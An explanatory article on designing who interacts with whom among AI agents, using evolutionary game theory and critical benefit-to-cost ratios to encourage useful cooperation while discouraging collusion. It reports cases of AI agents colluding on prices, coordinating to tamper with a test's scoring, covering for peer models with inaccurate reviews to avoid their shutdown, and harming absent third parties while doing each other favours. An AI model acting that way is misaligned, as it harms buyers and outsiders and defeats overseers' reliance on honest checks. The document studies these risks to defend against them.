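# Designing who interacts with whom among AI agents to promote cooperation without enabling collusion

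## What an interaction topology is and what a platform can change

An interaction topology is the pattern of who can interact with whom in a population of agents. Biologists and social scientists have studied such patterns in animals and people for decades. They now matter for software too, because companies run AI agents in groups, and someone decides which agents meet, exchange messages, trade or see each other's records. This decision-maker, the platform designer, may be the operator of an online marketplace, a cloud company or a few engineers inside one firm. Often nobody chooses the topology deliberately, and the default settings determine it.

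Research on evolution suggests that topology can determine whether cooperation survives in a population. The practical question for platform designers is whether they can arrange who interacts with whom so that agents cooperate in ways that benefit people, without also making it easier for agents to collude against people, for instance by keeping prices high.

### AI agents and how companies deploy them together

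An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little human oversight, usually a goal that a user has stated in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers build agents by giving an AI model access to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The model is normally a language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and responds to text with text. Anthropic's engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes agents as language models using tools in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which repeats the process until the task is finished.

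*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, breaks the same idea into four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. Memory matters here because an agent with no record of past dealings cannot treat a reliable partner differently from an unreliable one. Researchers also use "agent" more loosely. Economists apply the word to simple programs that learn what price to charge, and evolutionary theorists apply it to anything that follows a strategy and collects a payoff.

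In Anthropic's research system, for example, agents work under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines or checks their results. When a user asks a question, a lead agent makes a plan and creates several subagents, each of which searches for a different part of the answer. The subagents report to the lead agent, which writes the answer or orders more searches. The subagents do not coordinate with one another.

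Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a marketplace in which agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. It ran in channels of the office messaging system. Software looped through the agents at random, and on its turn an agent could post an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. No human stepped in once trading began. In the version that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

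In other settings each agent deals mainly with a few others. For example, a factory's purchasing agent might reorder parts from the same four suppliers' agents every week, while those suppliers also trade among themselves. These agents form a neighbourhood with few dealings outside it. Similar groups can form without anyone planning them. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that hundreds of thousands of agents have sorted themselves into communities on Moltbook, a social platform for agents only.

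### Drawing the pattern as a graph

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Here each point is an agent, and each line is a connection between two agents that can interact.

In a network of six agents, P, Q and R are all connected to one another, and so are S, T and U. R is also connected to S, which joins the two triangles. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is connected to, so P's neighbours are Q and R. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours, which is three for R and S and two for the others. Clustering is the extent to which an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. P has full clustering because Q and R are connected. R has less because its neighbours form three possible pairs (P and Q, P and S, Q and S), and only P and Q are connected.

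If we erase all the lines and connect R to each of the other five agents, R has a degree of five and the others each have a degree of one. R is now a hub, an agent with far more connections than most others, and no clustering remains. Mathematicians call this shape a star, and it is roughly the shape of an orchestrator with its workers. If we instead draw all fifteen possible lines, we get a complete graph, in which any agent can meet any other. Evolutionary theorists call such a population well mixed.

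An arrow on a line between two agents shows that information flows one way, and a weight shows how often they interact. Weights let a graph represent an agent that could deal with hundreds of others but in practice deals with four.

Researchers studying AI agents have begun to treat these shapes as something to choose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared layouts such as chains, stars and trees and found that task performance varied by up to 10% between them. Passaro and colleagues studied a simpler joint behaviour, in which pairs of agents try to settle on the same word. In their simulations, built on the recorded tendencies of four language models, the sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long as a complete graph to reach general agreement. They add that similar earlier studies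 mostly assumed a well-mixed population, which real deployments seldom have.

Settling on a word costs an agent nothing, though. Cooperation is harder to get, because it has a price.

### The donation game

Cooperation here means paying a cost *c* to give another agent a larger benefit *b*. The standard model is the donation game, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. An agent that defects pays nothing and gives nothing. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) sets out the payoffs as follows, with figures in brackets for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

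| Payoff to the agent that chooses the row | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *b* − *c* (2) | −*c* (−1) |
| Defect | *b* (3) | 0 (0) |

In either column, defecting earns exactly *c* more than cooperating. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the other agent cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other agent defects. In a single meeting, an agent that cares only about its own payoff will therefore defect. Two such agents earn nothing, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. This makes the donation game a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of conflict between individual and common interest.

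Suppose that strategies evolve, and those with high payoffs spread because their carriers have more offspring or because others copy them. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, so defectors always earn more, and their share grows until no cooperators remain. For cooperation to last, something has to change who receives the benefits. *Human cooperation* (2013), a review of the field, calls this a mechanism, defined as an interaction structure that can make selection favour cooperation over defection. The review lists five, including direct reciprocity (I help those who have helped me) and indirect reciprocity (I help those who are known for helping).

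### Network reciprocity

Network reciprocity is the mechanism that depends on topology. If each agent interacts with only a few neighbours, cooperators can end up next to each other. They then receive most of the benefits that cooperators provide, so they can do well where they would fail if agents interacted at random.

In this example, three of the six agents cooperate and three defect, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Each agent plays once with every neighbour. The table gives each agent's average payoff per meeting, averaged over the three agents of each kind.

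| Arrangement | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Two triangles, cooperators at P, Q and R | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Two triangles, cooperators at P, R and T | −0.2 | 2.2 |

When the cooperators are together in one triangle, they earn far more than the defectors. Behaviour could change at the border between the triangles, where R, a cooperator, is linked to S, a defector. R and S earn 1 each. R's other neighbours, P and Q, cooperate and earn 2 each, while S's other two neighbours defect and earn nothing. If agents tend to copy neighbours that earn more, R has reason to keep cooperating and S has reason to start.

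In the last row, the graph is the same but the cooperators are scattered, and they do even worse than in the mixed crowd. A sparse network therefore helps only if cooperators cluster. In the models, they cluster because agents copy their neighbours and so become like them. *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation* adds that in the standard model, the fewer neighbours a cooperator has, the larger the share of those neighbours that cooperate.

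In 1992, Nowak and May simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma on a square grid and observed that cooperators formed compact clusters and withstood the defectors around them (recounted in *Predicting transitions in cooperation levels from network connectivity*, 2021). Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues later found, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, that the success of cooperation depends on how the ratio of benefit to cost compares with the number of neighbours. Allen and colleagues extended the calculation to any graph.

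These results need caution when applied to software, because structure does not always promote cooperation. Hauert and Doebeli found that it can inhibit cooperation in some games, and *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to analyse each case separately. Allen and colleagues proved that even in the donation game, selection never favours cooperation on a star network, however large the benefit.

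The other caution is that the models assume agents imitate neighbours who earn higher payoffs. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, point out that people in experiments did not do this. Language-model agents may not either. If they don't, a network that favours cooperation in the models may have no effect on them, or may do harm.

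### Four things a designer can set

"Who interacts with whom" sounds like one decision. A platform designer really has four, and can change one while leaving the others alone.

The most direct thing a platform can change is who interacts with whom. A designer can let every agent approach every other, as in Project Deal, split the population into groups, or give each buyer's agent a shortlist of sellers. However, Ilami and Heydari (2026) note in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* that the task usually determines the interaction topology, as in a supply chain or an established division of labour, and that an operator cannot redraw it at will.

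Who sees whose record forms a separate graph, because an agent may trade with one set of agents and read the histories of another. Records can make cooperation possible where nothing else would. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies language-model agents in a donation game that pairs them at random and never pairs the same two twice. The recipient of a favour can never return it, so a self-interested agent has a reason to help only if its future partners learn how it behaved.

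But more visibility can also reduce cooperation. Ilami and Heydari kept the interactions of ten identical agents fixed and varied only how many of the others' past actions each agent could see. When the tempting choice for an individual agent was also good for the group, seeing more tended to help or made no difference. When agents could gain by leaving the effort to others, seeing more led more of them to do so, and in one such game the group did best when agents saw none of each other's individual choices. These results come from one small language model, and other models may behave differently, but they are still a good reason not to make every record public by default.

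A designer also decides whether connections are fixed or whether the agents or the platform can cut and add them during play. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* notes that much of the earlier theory let individuals change their strategy but not their social ties. Agents that can change their connections can leave a partner that defects, but the topology may then end up very different from the one the designer chose.

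Finally, a platform can change who assigns work. Agents can divide a task among themselves as peers, or an orchestrator can divide it for them. With an orchestrator, the result depends heavily on the quality of its instructions. Anthropic found that when its lead agent gave a vague order to research a semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The problem was poor division of labour rather than defection, so better incentives would not have fixed it.

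### Cooperation for whom

The donation game's payoff table covers only its two players. Real agents also affect outsiders, people who take no part in an interaction but gain or lose from it.

Two shops that use software to set their prices could each undercut the other and win its customers. If both hold back, each gives up some sales, but the other gains more than that. This is cooperation by the definition above, but customers pay higher prices as a result. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level in this way without any agreement or communication. The conditions that protect cooperators in the models, such as a small circle of regular partners and a clear view of what each has done, may well protect these shops too.

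The problem can take forms other than high prices. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI coordinated to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking, which led to a successful cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* cites earlier work by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, that names miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three ways groups of agents fail. A designer who works only on the first two will want agents that trust each other and keep their bargains, but these traits also make agents better able to collude. No property of the graph distinguishes cooperation from collusion, because they differ in how they affect people outside it.

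## Deciding which cooperation to encourage

Before choosing a topology, a designer has to decide which cooperation to encourage. This means listing every party the agents' dealings affect, including those with no agent on the platform, and what each gains or loses when the agents cooperate, compared with when they don't.

The entries should be about people and organisations rather than the agents' own scores. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) similarly defines collusion as actions that the platform operator judges harmful to other agents or outside parties, whether or not the agents acted in secret or intended to collude. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a company ended up worse off, although no agent did.

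### Who gains and who loses

| What the agents do | People the agents work for | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on a correct result | Gain | Gain, or notice no difference |
| Keep prices high together | Sellers gain | Buyers lose |
| Cover for each other's bad work | Lose | Often lose too |

When a research agent finds the right figure and passes it to the others, it saves them from repeating the search with little effort of its own. The user gets a better answer sooner, and nobody is harmed. With cooperation like this, the main risk is that it fails. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated two driving agents that shared the goal of making way for an ambulance, which would also have helped the patient inside. They had trained one agent on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over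 to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

When seller agents keep prices high, the firms that run them profit at buyers' expense. Hammond and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Agents can also cooperate against the people they work for. For example, an agent that checks another's work might approve it despite its faults. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model, overriding the goals its user had set. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) notes that agents supervising other agents may therefore give inaccurate reviews when a poor review could lead to a shutdown. Several methods for keeping AI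 systems safe depend on one system checking another honestly, so this problem matters beyond any single company.

The same act can belong in different rows of the table, depending on the setting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, lists kinds of cooperation that societies forbid, including students sharing answers during an exam. Passing on a correct answer is helpful in a research team, but it defeats the purpose if a company has given two agents the same problem so that it can compare their answers, because the answers are no longer independent.

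### A worked example with four sellers

The market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is simple enough that we can fill in the list with numbers. Four sellers each offer one product, which costs the seller 1 per unit, and all set their prices at the same time in every round. Every product has a quality of 2, but buyers differ in which one they prefer. The differentiation parameter, set to 0.25, controls how strong these preferences are. The smaller it is, the more buyers a seller wins with a small price cut.

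Buyers divide themselves among the sellers according to logit demand, a standard formula in economics. Each seller has an attraction that depends on its price *p*:

attraction = exp((2 − *p*) / 0.25)

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. A seller's share of the buyers is then:

share = its own attraction / (sum of all four attractions + 1)

The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. A seller's profit is its share multiplied by the difference between its price and its cost.

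The competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, is 1.33. Each attraction is then about 14.5 and the denominator about 59.1, so each seller serves 24.6% of buyers and earns a profit of 0.08. If the four instead maximize their joint profit, as a monopolist owning all four would, they charge 2.05. Each then serves 19.1% of buyers but makes over three times as much on each sale, so its profit rises to 0.20.

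A seller that holds its price at 2.05 is cooperating in the donation game's sense. Lee calculates that if one seller cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's would fall to 0.08. By not cutting, it gives up 0.14 and leaves its three rivals better off by about 0.37 in total. A designer who looked only at the sellers would see a benefit more than two and a half times the cost, and might well pick a network that protects this cooperation.

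The list's measure for buyers is consumer surplus, the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay. In this model, it equals 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the share formula. (With no sellers, the denominator would be 1 and the surplus 0.) Consumer surplus is 0.25 × ln 59.1, or about 1.02, at the competitive price and 0.25 × ln 4.22, or about 0.36, at the monopoly price.

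| Per round | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of all four sellers | 0.326 | 0.804 | +0.478 |
| Consumer surplus | 1.020 | 0.360 | −0.660 |
| Total | 1.346 | 1.164 | −0.182 |

The sellers together gain about 0.48 a round and the buyers lose about 0.66, so full cooperation among the sellers lowers the total by about 0.18. Most of the buyers' loss, about 0.55, is extra money that those who still buy pay the sellers. The rest comes from lost sales, as the share of buyers who buy nothing rises from under 2% to almost 24%. The buyers who stop buying lose about 0.11 of surplus, and the sellers lose about 0.07 of profit that they would have made from them at the competitive price. These two losses account for the fall in the total.

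Adding the buyers' and sellers' results together assumes that money is worth the same to both. The conclusion is not very sensitive to this assumption, because money would have to be worth about 1.4 times as much to a seller as to a buyer for the sellers' cooperation to produce a net benefit.

The buyers also need their own row because profits can mislead a designer about how buyers fare. If all four sellers charged 3.00, far above the monopoly price, each would earn only 0.03, less than half the competitive profit. A designer who watched only profits might mistake this for fierce competition, but consumer surplus would be just 0.02. Some of the language-model sellers in Lee's experiment did settle at 3.00.

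### Harm that agents could avoid

When sellers cooperate to keep prices high, buyers lose whatever method the sellers use, because the high price is the sellers' goal. In other situations, agents could help each other without hurting anyone but choose a harmful way of doing it. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, classify opportunities for one agent to do another a favour by whether harm to others can be avoided. An opportunity is benign if every way of doing the favour is safe for others, avoidable if some ways are safe and some harmful, and conflicting if all of them are harmful.

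Their experiment measured how often one agent's favour to another caused avoidable harm to third parties. Two coding agents worked on separate tasks in a shared collection of program files. Sometimes one agent's task required a change to a file that the other owned, and the owner could make the change as a favour, though it earned nothing for doing so. Other teams' services relied on the same files, but these teams were absent, and by default the agents did not know that their changes might harm them. In tasks where the obvious change would break an absent team's service, 43.7% of completed favours did break it, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate was under 2% for Anthropic's model and ranged from 25% to 75% for the other three.

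Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm done by agents running on OpenAI's model. When the agents received feedback on exactly which code had broken something, the share of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, and the agents did favours on 87% of tasks instead of 77.5%. A penalty for causing harm cut the share almost as much, to 24.1%, but the agents then did favours on only 70.5% of tasks.

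A designer therefore has reason to separate the avoidable cases on the list from the conflicting ones. Where the harm is avoidable, it may be enough to leave the connections in place and tell the agents whom they are hurting, although a fifth of favours in this experiment still did harm. Price-holding is a conflicting case. Feedback will not help sellers find a harmless way to overcharge, so the designer has to make it harder for them to cooperate.

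### Whose objections count

Research on multi-agent risk generally defines bad cooperation as unwanted cooperation. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by how far the agents' goals overlap and whether people want the agents to cooperate. When people want cooperation, agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, and agents with different goals can end up in conflict. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate against people's wishes, for example when people want them to compete.

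This definition is broader than the usual idea of collusion, which involves secret and often illegal dealings at someone else's expense. A simple pricing algorithm may have no intentions, and existing law may not cover what it does. The definition also includes agents that have no reason to compete but are "jointly misaligned", meaning that they work together smoothly towards something people do not want. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable, but warn that collusion may get worse. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise uses "collusion" for agents cooperating "in an undesired manner".

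These definitions do not specify whose objections matter. The four sellers want the high price and their buyers do not. Forbidding any cooperation that leaves an outsider worse off would rule out ordinary trade. When a seller cuts its price to 1.50 and buyers accept, both sides benefit but each rival seller loses 0.12 a round, and few people would want a platform to protect the rivals from this. A designer therefore has to record every loss and then judge which ones count. Losing customers to a better offer is a normal part of competition, but competition should prevent the harm to buyers who pay more because no seller makes a better offer.

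*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* offers a more optimistic starting point, the hypothesis that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to benefit people on balance. One argument for it is that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while harm to those left out is a side effect that will often be smaller. In the four-seller market, however, the harm to buyers (0.66) is larger than the gain to sellers (0.48). This does not refute the hypothesis, which is about abilities that improve across a whole society, for buyers as well as sellers. But a designer usually decides about one market at a time, and there the ability to cooperate may be limited to one side, so the designer still needs the list.

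### Partners in one matter, rivals in another

Even a list that covers every pair of agents can go wrong, because the same two agents may be partners in one matter and rivals in another. The factory in the earlier example buys parts from four suppliers whose agents also trade among themselves. The factory gets its parts on time if the suppliers help each other when stock runs short, but it pays more if they help each other keep their bids high.

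Experiments with people suggest that cooperation on one matter can spread to another. In *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024) had pairs of students set prices in one market and then in a second, where the lower price won all the sales. The players changed partners after every round. In sessions where pairs could make a binding agreement on the first market's price, the share of games in which the second market's price was above the competitive level rose from 40% to 63%, even though the pairs could not discuss the second market.

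The effect appeared only under certain conditions. With three sellers, prices in the second market stayed close to the competitive level whether or not the players could make agreements in the first. Pairs that stayed together throughout kept prices high even without an agreement, and having one made no significant difference. The effect was also absent among players whose choices in a separate test showed that they cared almost entirely about their own earnings. This fits the idea that the others were rewarding a partner who had cooperated earlier. Language-model agents may be more or less inclined than people to reward past cooperation.

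Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, similarly found that players in an experiment colluded more on price in periods when they had signed a research contract with each other.

One remedy is to keep partners in one market from meeting as rivals in the next. Hinloopen and colleagues tested this by giving each player a different opponent in the second market. The average price there was 54.12, compared with 53.45 when no agreements were possible and 55.30 when players made agreements and then faced the same opponent. The 54.12 average did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the result only weakly supports the remedy.

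The list should therefore have a separate entry for each matter that a pair of agents deals with, and the designer may need a separate graph for each matter. For the factory, one graph would connect the suppliers' agents to each other for sharing stock, and another would connect each supplier only to the factory for bidding. If a supplier uses the same agent for both, and that agent remembers who helped it last week, cooperation on stock may still carry over into bidding.

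## Calculating whether a network favours cooperation, and changing it so that it does

After choosing which cooperation to encourage and drawing a network for it, a designer needs to find out whether the network helps. Evolutionary theorists measure this with one number, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio. If a network's critical ratio is 4, selection favours cooperation when a favour's benefit to the recipient is more than 4 times its cost to the giver. Some networks have no critical ratio, so selection never favours cooperation on them, however valuable the favours are.

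### The model

The most general method comes from Allen and colleagues. In their model, each agent either always cooperates or always defects, and the following steps repeat:

1. Every agent plays the donation game with all its neighbours and takes the average of its payoffs.
2. One agent, picked at random, reconsiders its strategy.
3. That agent copies one of its neighbours. The chance of copying a particular neighbour is proportional to 1 + δ × (the neighbour's payoff), multiplied by the weight of the connection if the connections have weights.

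The number δ (delta) is the strength of selection. If δ is zero, payoffs make no difference and agents copy at random. The method assumes weak selection, meaning δ is above zero but so small that a high payoff gives a neighbour only a slightly better chance of being copied.

Eventually all agents have the same strategy. If one cooperator starts at a random place among *N* − 1 defectors and agents copy each other at random, cooperation takes over the population with probability 1/*N*. The network favours cooperation if selection makes that probability higher.

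### Deriving the critical ratio

Whether a network favours cooperation depends on how often cooperators end up next to each other. Allen and colleagues calculate this by tracing strategies backwards. An agent copied its strategy from a neighbour, which had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Under random copying, this trail is a random walk on the graph. The trails of two agents eventually meet at a common source, and the expected number of steps before they meet is called the coalescence time, written τ (tau). Agents with a short coalescence time usually share a strategy.

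For two different agents *i* and *j*, the coalescence time satisfies this equation:

τ(*i*, *j*) = 1 + ½ × (average of τ(*k*, *j*) over *i*'s neighbours *k*) + ½ × (average of τ(*i*, *k*) over *j*'s neighbours *k*)

In each step, one of the two trails, chosen with equal chance, moves to a neighbour. If *i* and *j* are the same agent, the time is zero. Each pair of agents has one linear equation, so a network of 100 agents has 4,950 equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

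The critical ratio depends on only three averages of these times. Each average, *t*ₙ, is the average coalescence time between the first and last agents on a random walk of *n* steps along the graph, where the first agent is chosen with probability proportional to its degree. Allen and colleagues show that *t*ₙ is also the expected time during which the two agents have different strategies, so they share a strategy for *T* − *t*ₙ, where *T* is the total time until one strategy takes over.

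When an agent reconsiders, its neighbours compete to be copied, and they are two steps from each other. A cooperator therefore has to earn more, on average, than an agent two steps away:

- The cooperator pays *c* for the whole time *T*. It receives *b* while its neighbour also cooperates, which is for a time *T* − *t*₁.
- The agent two steps away pays *c* only while it cooperates, for a time *T* − *t*₂. It receives *b* while its own neighbour cooperates. That neighbour is three steps from the first cooperator, so the time is *T* − *t*₃.

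Selection favours cooperation if

*b*(*T* − *t*₁) − *cT* > *b*(*T* − *t*₃) − *c*(*T* − *t*₂)

*T* cancels, which leaves *b*(*t*₃ − *t*₁) > *ct*₂. The critical ratio is therefore

(*b*/*c*)\* = *t*₂ / (*t*₃ − *t*₁)

The denominator measures how much longer a cooperator has a cooperating neighbour than its competitor does. If it is zero, cooperators have no such advantage and there is no critical ratio. If it is negative, the formula gives a negative number, and selection may favour spite, which means accepting a lower payoff to harm others.

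The earlier network of two triangles, PQR and STU, joined between R and S, is small enough to solve by hand. The coalescence time is 3.2 for P and Q, 4.4 for P and R, 8.1 for R and S, 10.6 for P and S, and 12.6 for P and T. The averages are *t*₁ = 4.58, *t*₂ = 3.58 and *t*₃ = 4.99, so the critical ratio is about 8.9.

Selection therefore works against cooperation at the earlier benefit of 3 times the cost, even though three cooperators filling one triangle did better than the defectors. The calculation starts with a single cooperator rather than a full triangle of them, and that cooperator has to spread within its triangle by competing with the agents it helps.

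### Few neighbours, strong ties and small groups

If every agent has the same number of neighbours, *k*, the critical ratio has a simple formula:

(*b*/*c*)\* = (*N* − 2) / (*N*/*k* − 2)

The table shows the results for 100 agents.

| Neighbours per agent | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 |
| 10 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 32.7 |
| 49 | 2,401 |
| 50 or more | None |

In a very large population the critical ratio is *k*, as Ohtsuki and colleagues found. In a smaller population the ratio is higher, and once each agent is connected to half the population, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

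Even where selection favours cooperation, a lone cooperator's strategy will probably fail to take over the population. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) gives a formula for the chance that it succeeds. For 100 agents with four neighbours each, a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and a selection strength δ of 0.025, the chance is about 1.2%, compared with 1% under random copying. The difference matters more over a long period. If agents very occasionally switched strategy at random, the population would spend about 61% of its time with everyone cooperating.

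Cutting an agent off from most of the population may be impractical, but a designer can get a similar effect by changing how often agents deal with each other. Suppose that in a large population each agent has one regular partner, with a connection of weight *w*, and *k* other neighbours with connections of weight 1. The critical ratio is then

(*b*/*c*)\* = (*w* + *k*)² / (*w*² + *k*)

When each agent has four neighbours besides its partner, the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation must exceed falls from 5 when *w* is 1 to about 1.9 when *w* is 10. As *w* grows, this threshold approaches 1, where selection favours any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost. Allen and colleagues conclude that cooperation does best where pairs of agents have strong ties, because an agent that helps its partner is then likely to receive its partner's help.

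This works even if every agent can still meet every other agent. With 100 agents, a complete graph has no critical ratio. If each agent has about half of its dealings with one regular partner and spreads the rest evenly over the other 98 agents, the critical ratio is 4.1. A marketplace could stay open to all and still favour cooperation if it matched agents with the same partner often enough.

A designer can also divide the population into groups. If contact between groups is very rare, the critical ratio for 100 agents is 2,401 with two groups of 50, 10.8 with ten groups of ten, and 3.1 with 25 groups of four. Calculations by Allen and colleagues suggest that, for a given number of groups, equal sizes are best.

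These formulas also apply to cooperation that a designer wants to prevent. In the earlier market with four sellers, holding the price high gave a seller's rivals about 2.6 times what it cost the seller. All four compete with one another, so *N* is 4 and *k* is 3, and there is no critical ratio. If 100 sellers stood in a ring and each competed only with the two beside it, the critical ratio would be 2.04, and selection would favour holding the price high if the benefit were still 2.6 times the cost. A designer who wants to prevent collusion among rivals should therefore look for a graph with a high critical ratio or none. This is only a rough check, because many pricing programs learn by trial and error rather than by copying each other.

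### Who can copy whom

So far, we have assumed that agents copy the same neighbours they interact with. On a platform, the two groups may differ. For example, an agent might trade with four partners but see the strategies of hundreds of agents on a public ranking. Allen and colleagues extend their formula to populations with one graph for interactions and another for copying.

If every agent is equally likely to copy any other, the extended formula gives −(*N* − 1) whatever the graph of dealings looks like, so selection never favours cooperation. This is because copies of a cooperator's strategy turn up at random places in the trading network, so cooperators do not cluster. In this model, a platform designer would therefore get no benefit from limiting who trades with whom if all agents learn from one shared list of successful strategies.

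### Joining stars and groups

In a star, all the outer agents receive the same benefit from the hub. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff, so the outer agents that cooperate always earn less than the ones that defect. This makes the hub more likely to copy a defector when it reconsiders. An outer agent can copy only the hub, so payoffs make no difference to its choice. Cooperation never has an advantage, so a star has no critical ratio.

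Adding a single connection changes this. Allen and colleagues call such alterations to a network "graph surgery", and the table gives their results for stars with many outer agents.

| Network | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| One star | None |
| Two stars, joined from an outer agent to the other hub | 3 |
| Two stars, joined between outer agents | 2.8 |
| Two stars, joined at their hubs | 2.5 |
| Five stars, with all hubs joined to each other | 1.75 |
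| Very many stars, with all hubs joined to each other | 1.5 |

If two stars are joined at their hubs, with cooperators filling one and defectors the other, the cooperating hub earns almost *b* − *c*, while the outer agents in the defecting star earn nothing. The defecting hub can see that the cooperating hub does better than its own outer agents, and may copy it. The number of outer agents has little effect on the critical ratio, which is 2.7 instead of 2.5 when each star has ten.

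An orchestrator and its workers form roughly a star, so a designer might naturally join several such teams through their orchestrators. These figures depend on agents comparing average payoffs. If agents compare totals, a hub's payoff grows with its number of neighbours, and the designer needs a different formula, which Allen and colleagues also provide.

Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) show in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* that joining also works for groups that are complete graphs, which never favour cooperation on their own. If one connection joins two large groups of *n* agents, the critical ratio is about *n*². For groups of 50 that is about 2,500, which is too high to be useful. Placing one intermediary agent between the groups lowers the ratio to about 1,000, and placing two in a row lowers it to about 200. If ten groups of 50 are joined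 in a ring, the ratio is only about 63.

The same happened in less tidy networks. In one example, Fotouhi and colleagues took four random networks. Three never favoured cooperation, and the fourth had a critical ratio of about 43. After they added a few connections between the four, the combined network had a critical ratio of about 14. They also divided real friendship networks, including those of two school classes and a karate club, into communities, and found that each whole network was better for cooperation than any of its communities.

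A market in which every buyer can deal with every seller, but buyers don't deal with each other and neither do sellers, has no critical ratio, for much the same reason as a star. Joining two such markets, each with *n* buyers and *n* sellers, by a single connection between two buyers or two sellers gives a critical ratio of about 2*n*.

When two networks that already favoured cooperation were joined, the combined network sometimes favoured it less strongly, although Fotouhi and colleagues found no case in which joining prevented it. A designer with small teams that already work well therefore has no general reason to connect them.

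### How far simple measures can be trusted

The average number of neighbours, or average degree, can't replace calculating the critical ratio, because graphs with the same average degree often have very different ratios. Allen and colleagues found this by testing 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 agents, generated with ten different methods. Of these graphs, 71% had a critical ratio, and it was always above the average degree. As the average degree rose, cooperation became harder and eventually impossible.

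Knowing every agent's degree is not enough to determine the critical ratio either. Among the 112 connected graphs of six agents, some have identical lists of degrees but different critical ratios. Only 43 of the 112 have a critical ratio at all. A low average degree is a sensible starting point, but the designer should still solve the equations for the actual network.

The critical ratio can also mislead when a designer compares two networks. McAvoy and Allen give an example of two 50-agent networks, one of which has a lower critical ratio and so favours cooperation at some benefits where the other does not. But when the benefit is 10 times the cost, which is above both ratios, selection raises a lone cooperator's chance of taking over by more on the other network. The critical ratio shows where cooperation starts to have an advantage, but not how large the advantage is beyond that point.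 If the designer knows roughly what benefit and cost to expect, it is better to compare the chances of a takeover at those values.

Richter (2019) notes in *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs* that networks which give a new strategy a better chance of taking over generally also make the takeover slower.

### Where to place the cooperators

A platform may be able to choose where cooperative agents start, for example by placing agents it has configured in certain positions. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, the position of a single cooperator doesn't affect whether the network favours cooperation. With two or more cooperators, both their arrangement and the details of the network matter, as Richter showed in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (2018).

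In the 2019 study, Richter tried every starting arrangement on every graph of up to 14 agents in which all agents have the same number of neighbours, with a minimum of three. Graphs with three neighbours per agent gave the best results. The best of these had many short loops and consisted of blocks joined through single agents, so cooperators could establish themselves in one block before spreading to the next.

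These differences disappear as populations grow. McAvoy and Allen's formula, which applies to any starting arrangement, can be used to check this on a ring where half the agents cooperate. On a ring of 12, the critical ratio is 2.19 if the cooperators are all together and 2.5 if they alternate with defectors. On a ring of 100, the ratios are 2.00 and 2.04. Under weak selection, placing cooperators carefully therefore helps little in a large population of equally connected agents.

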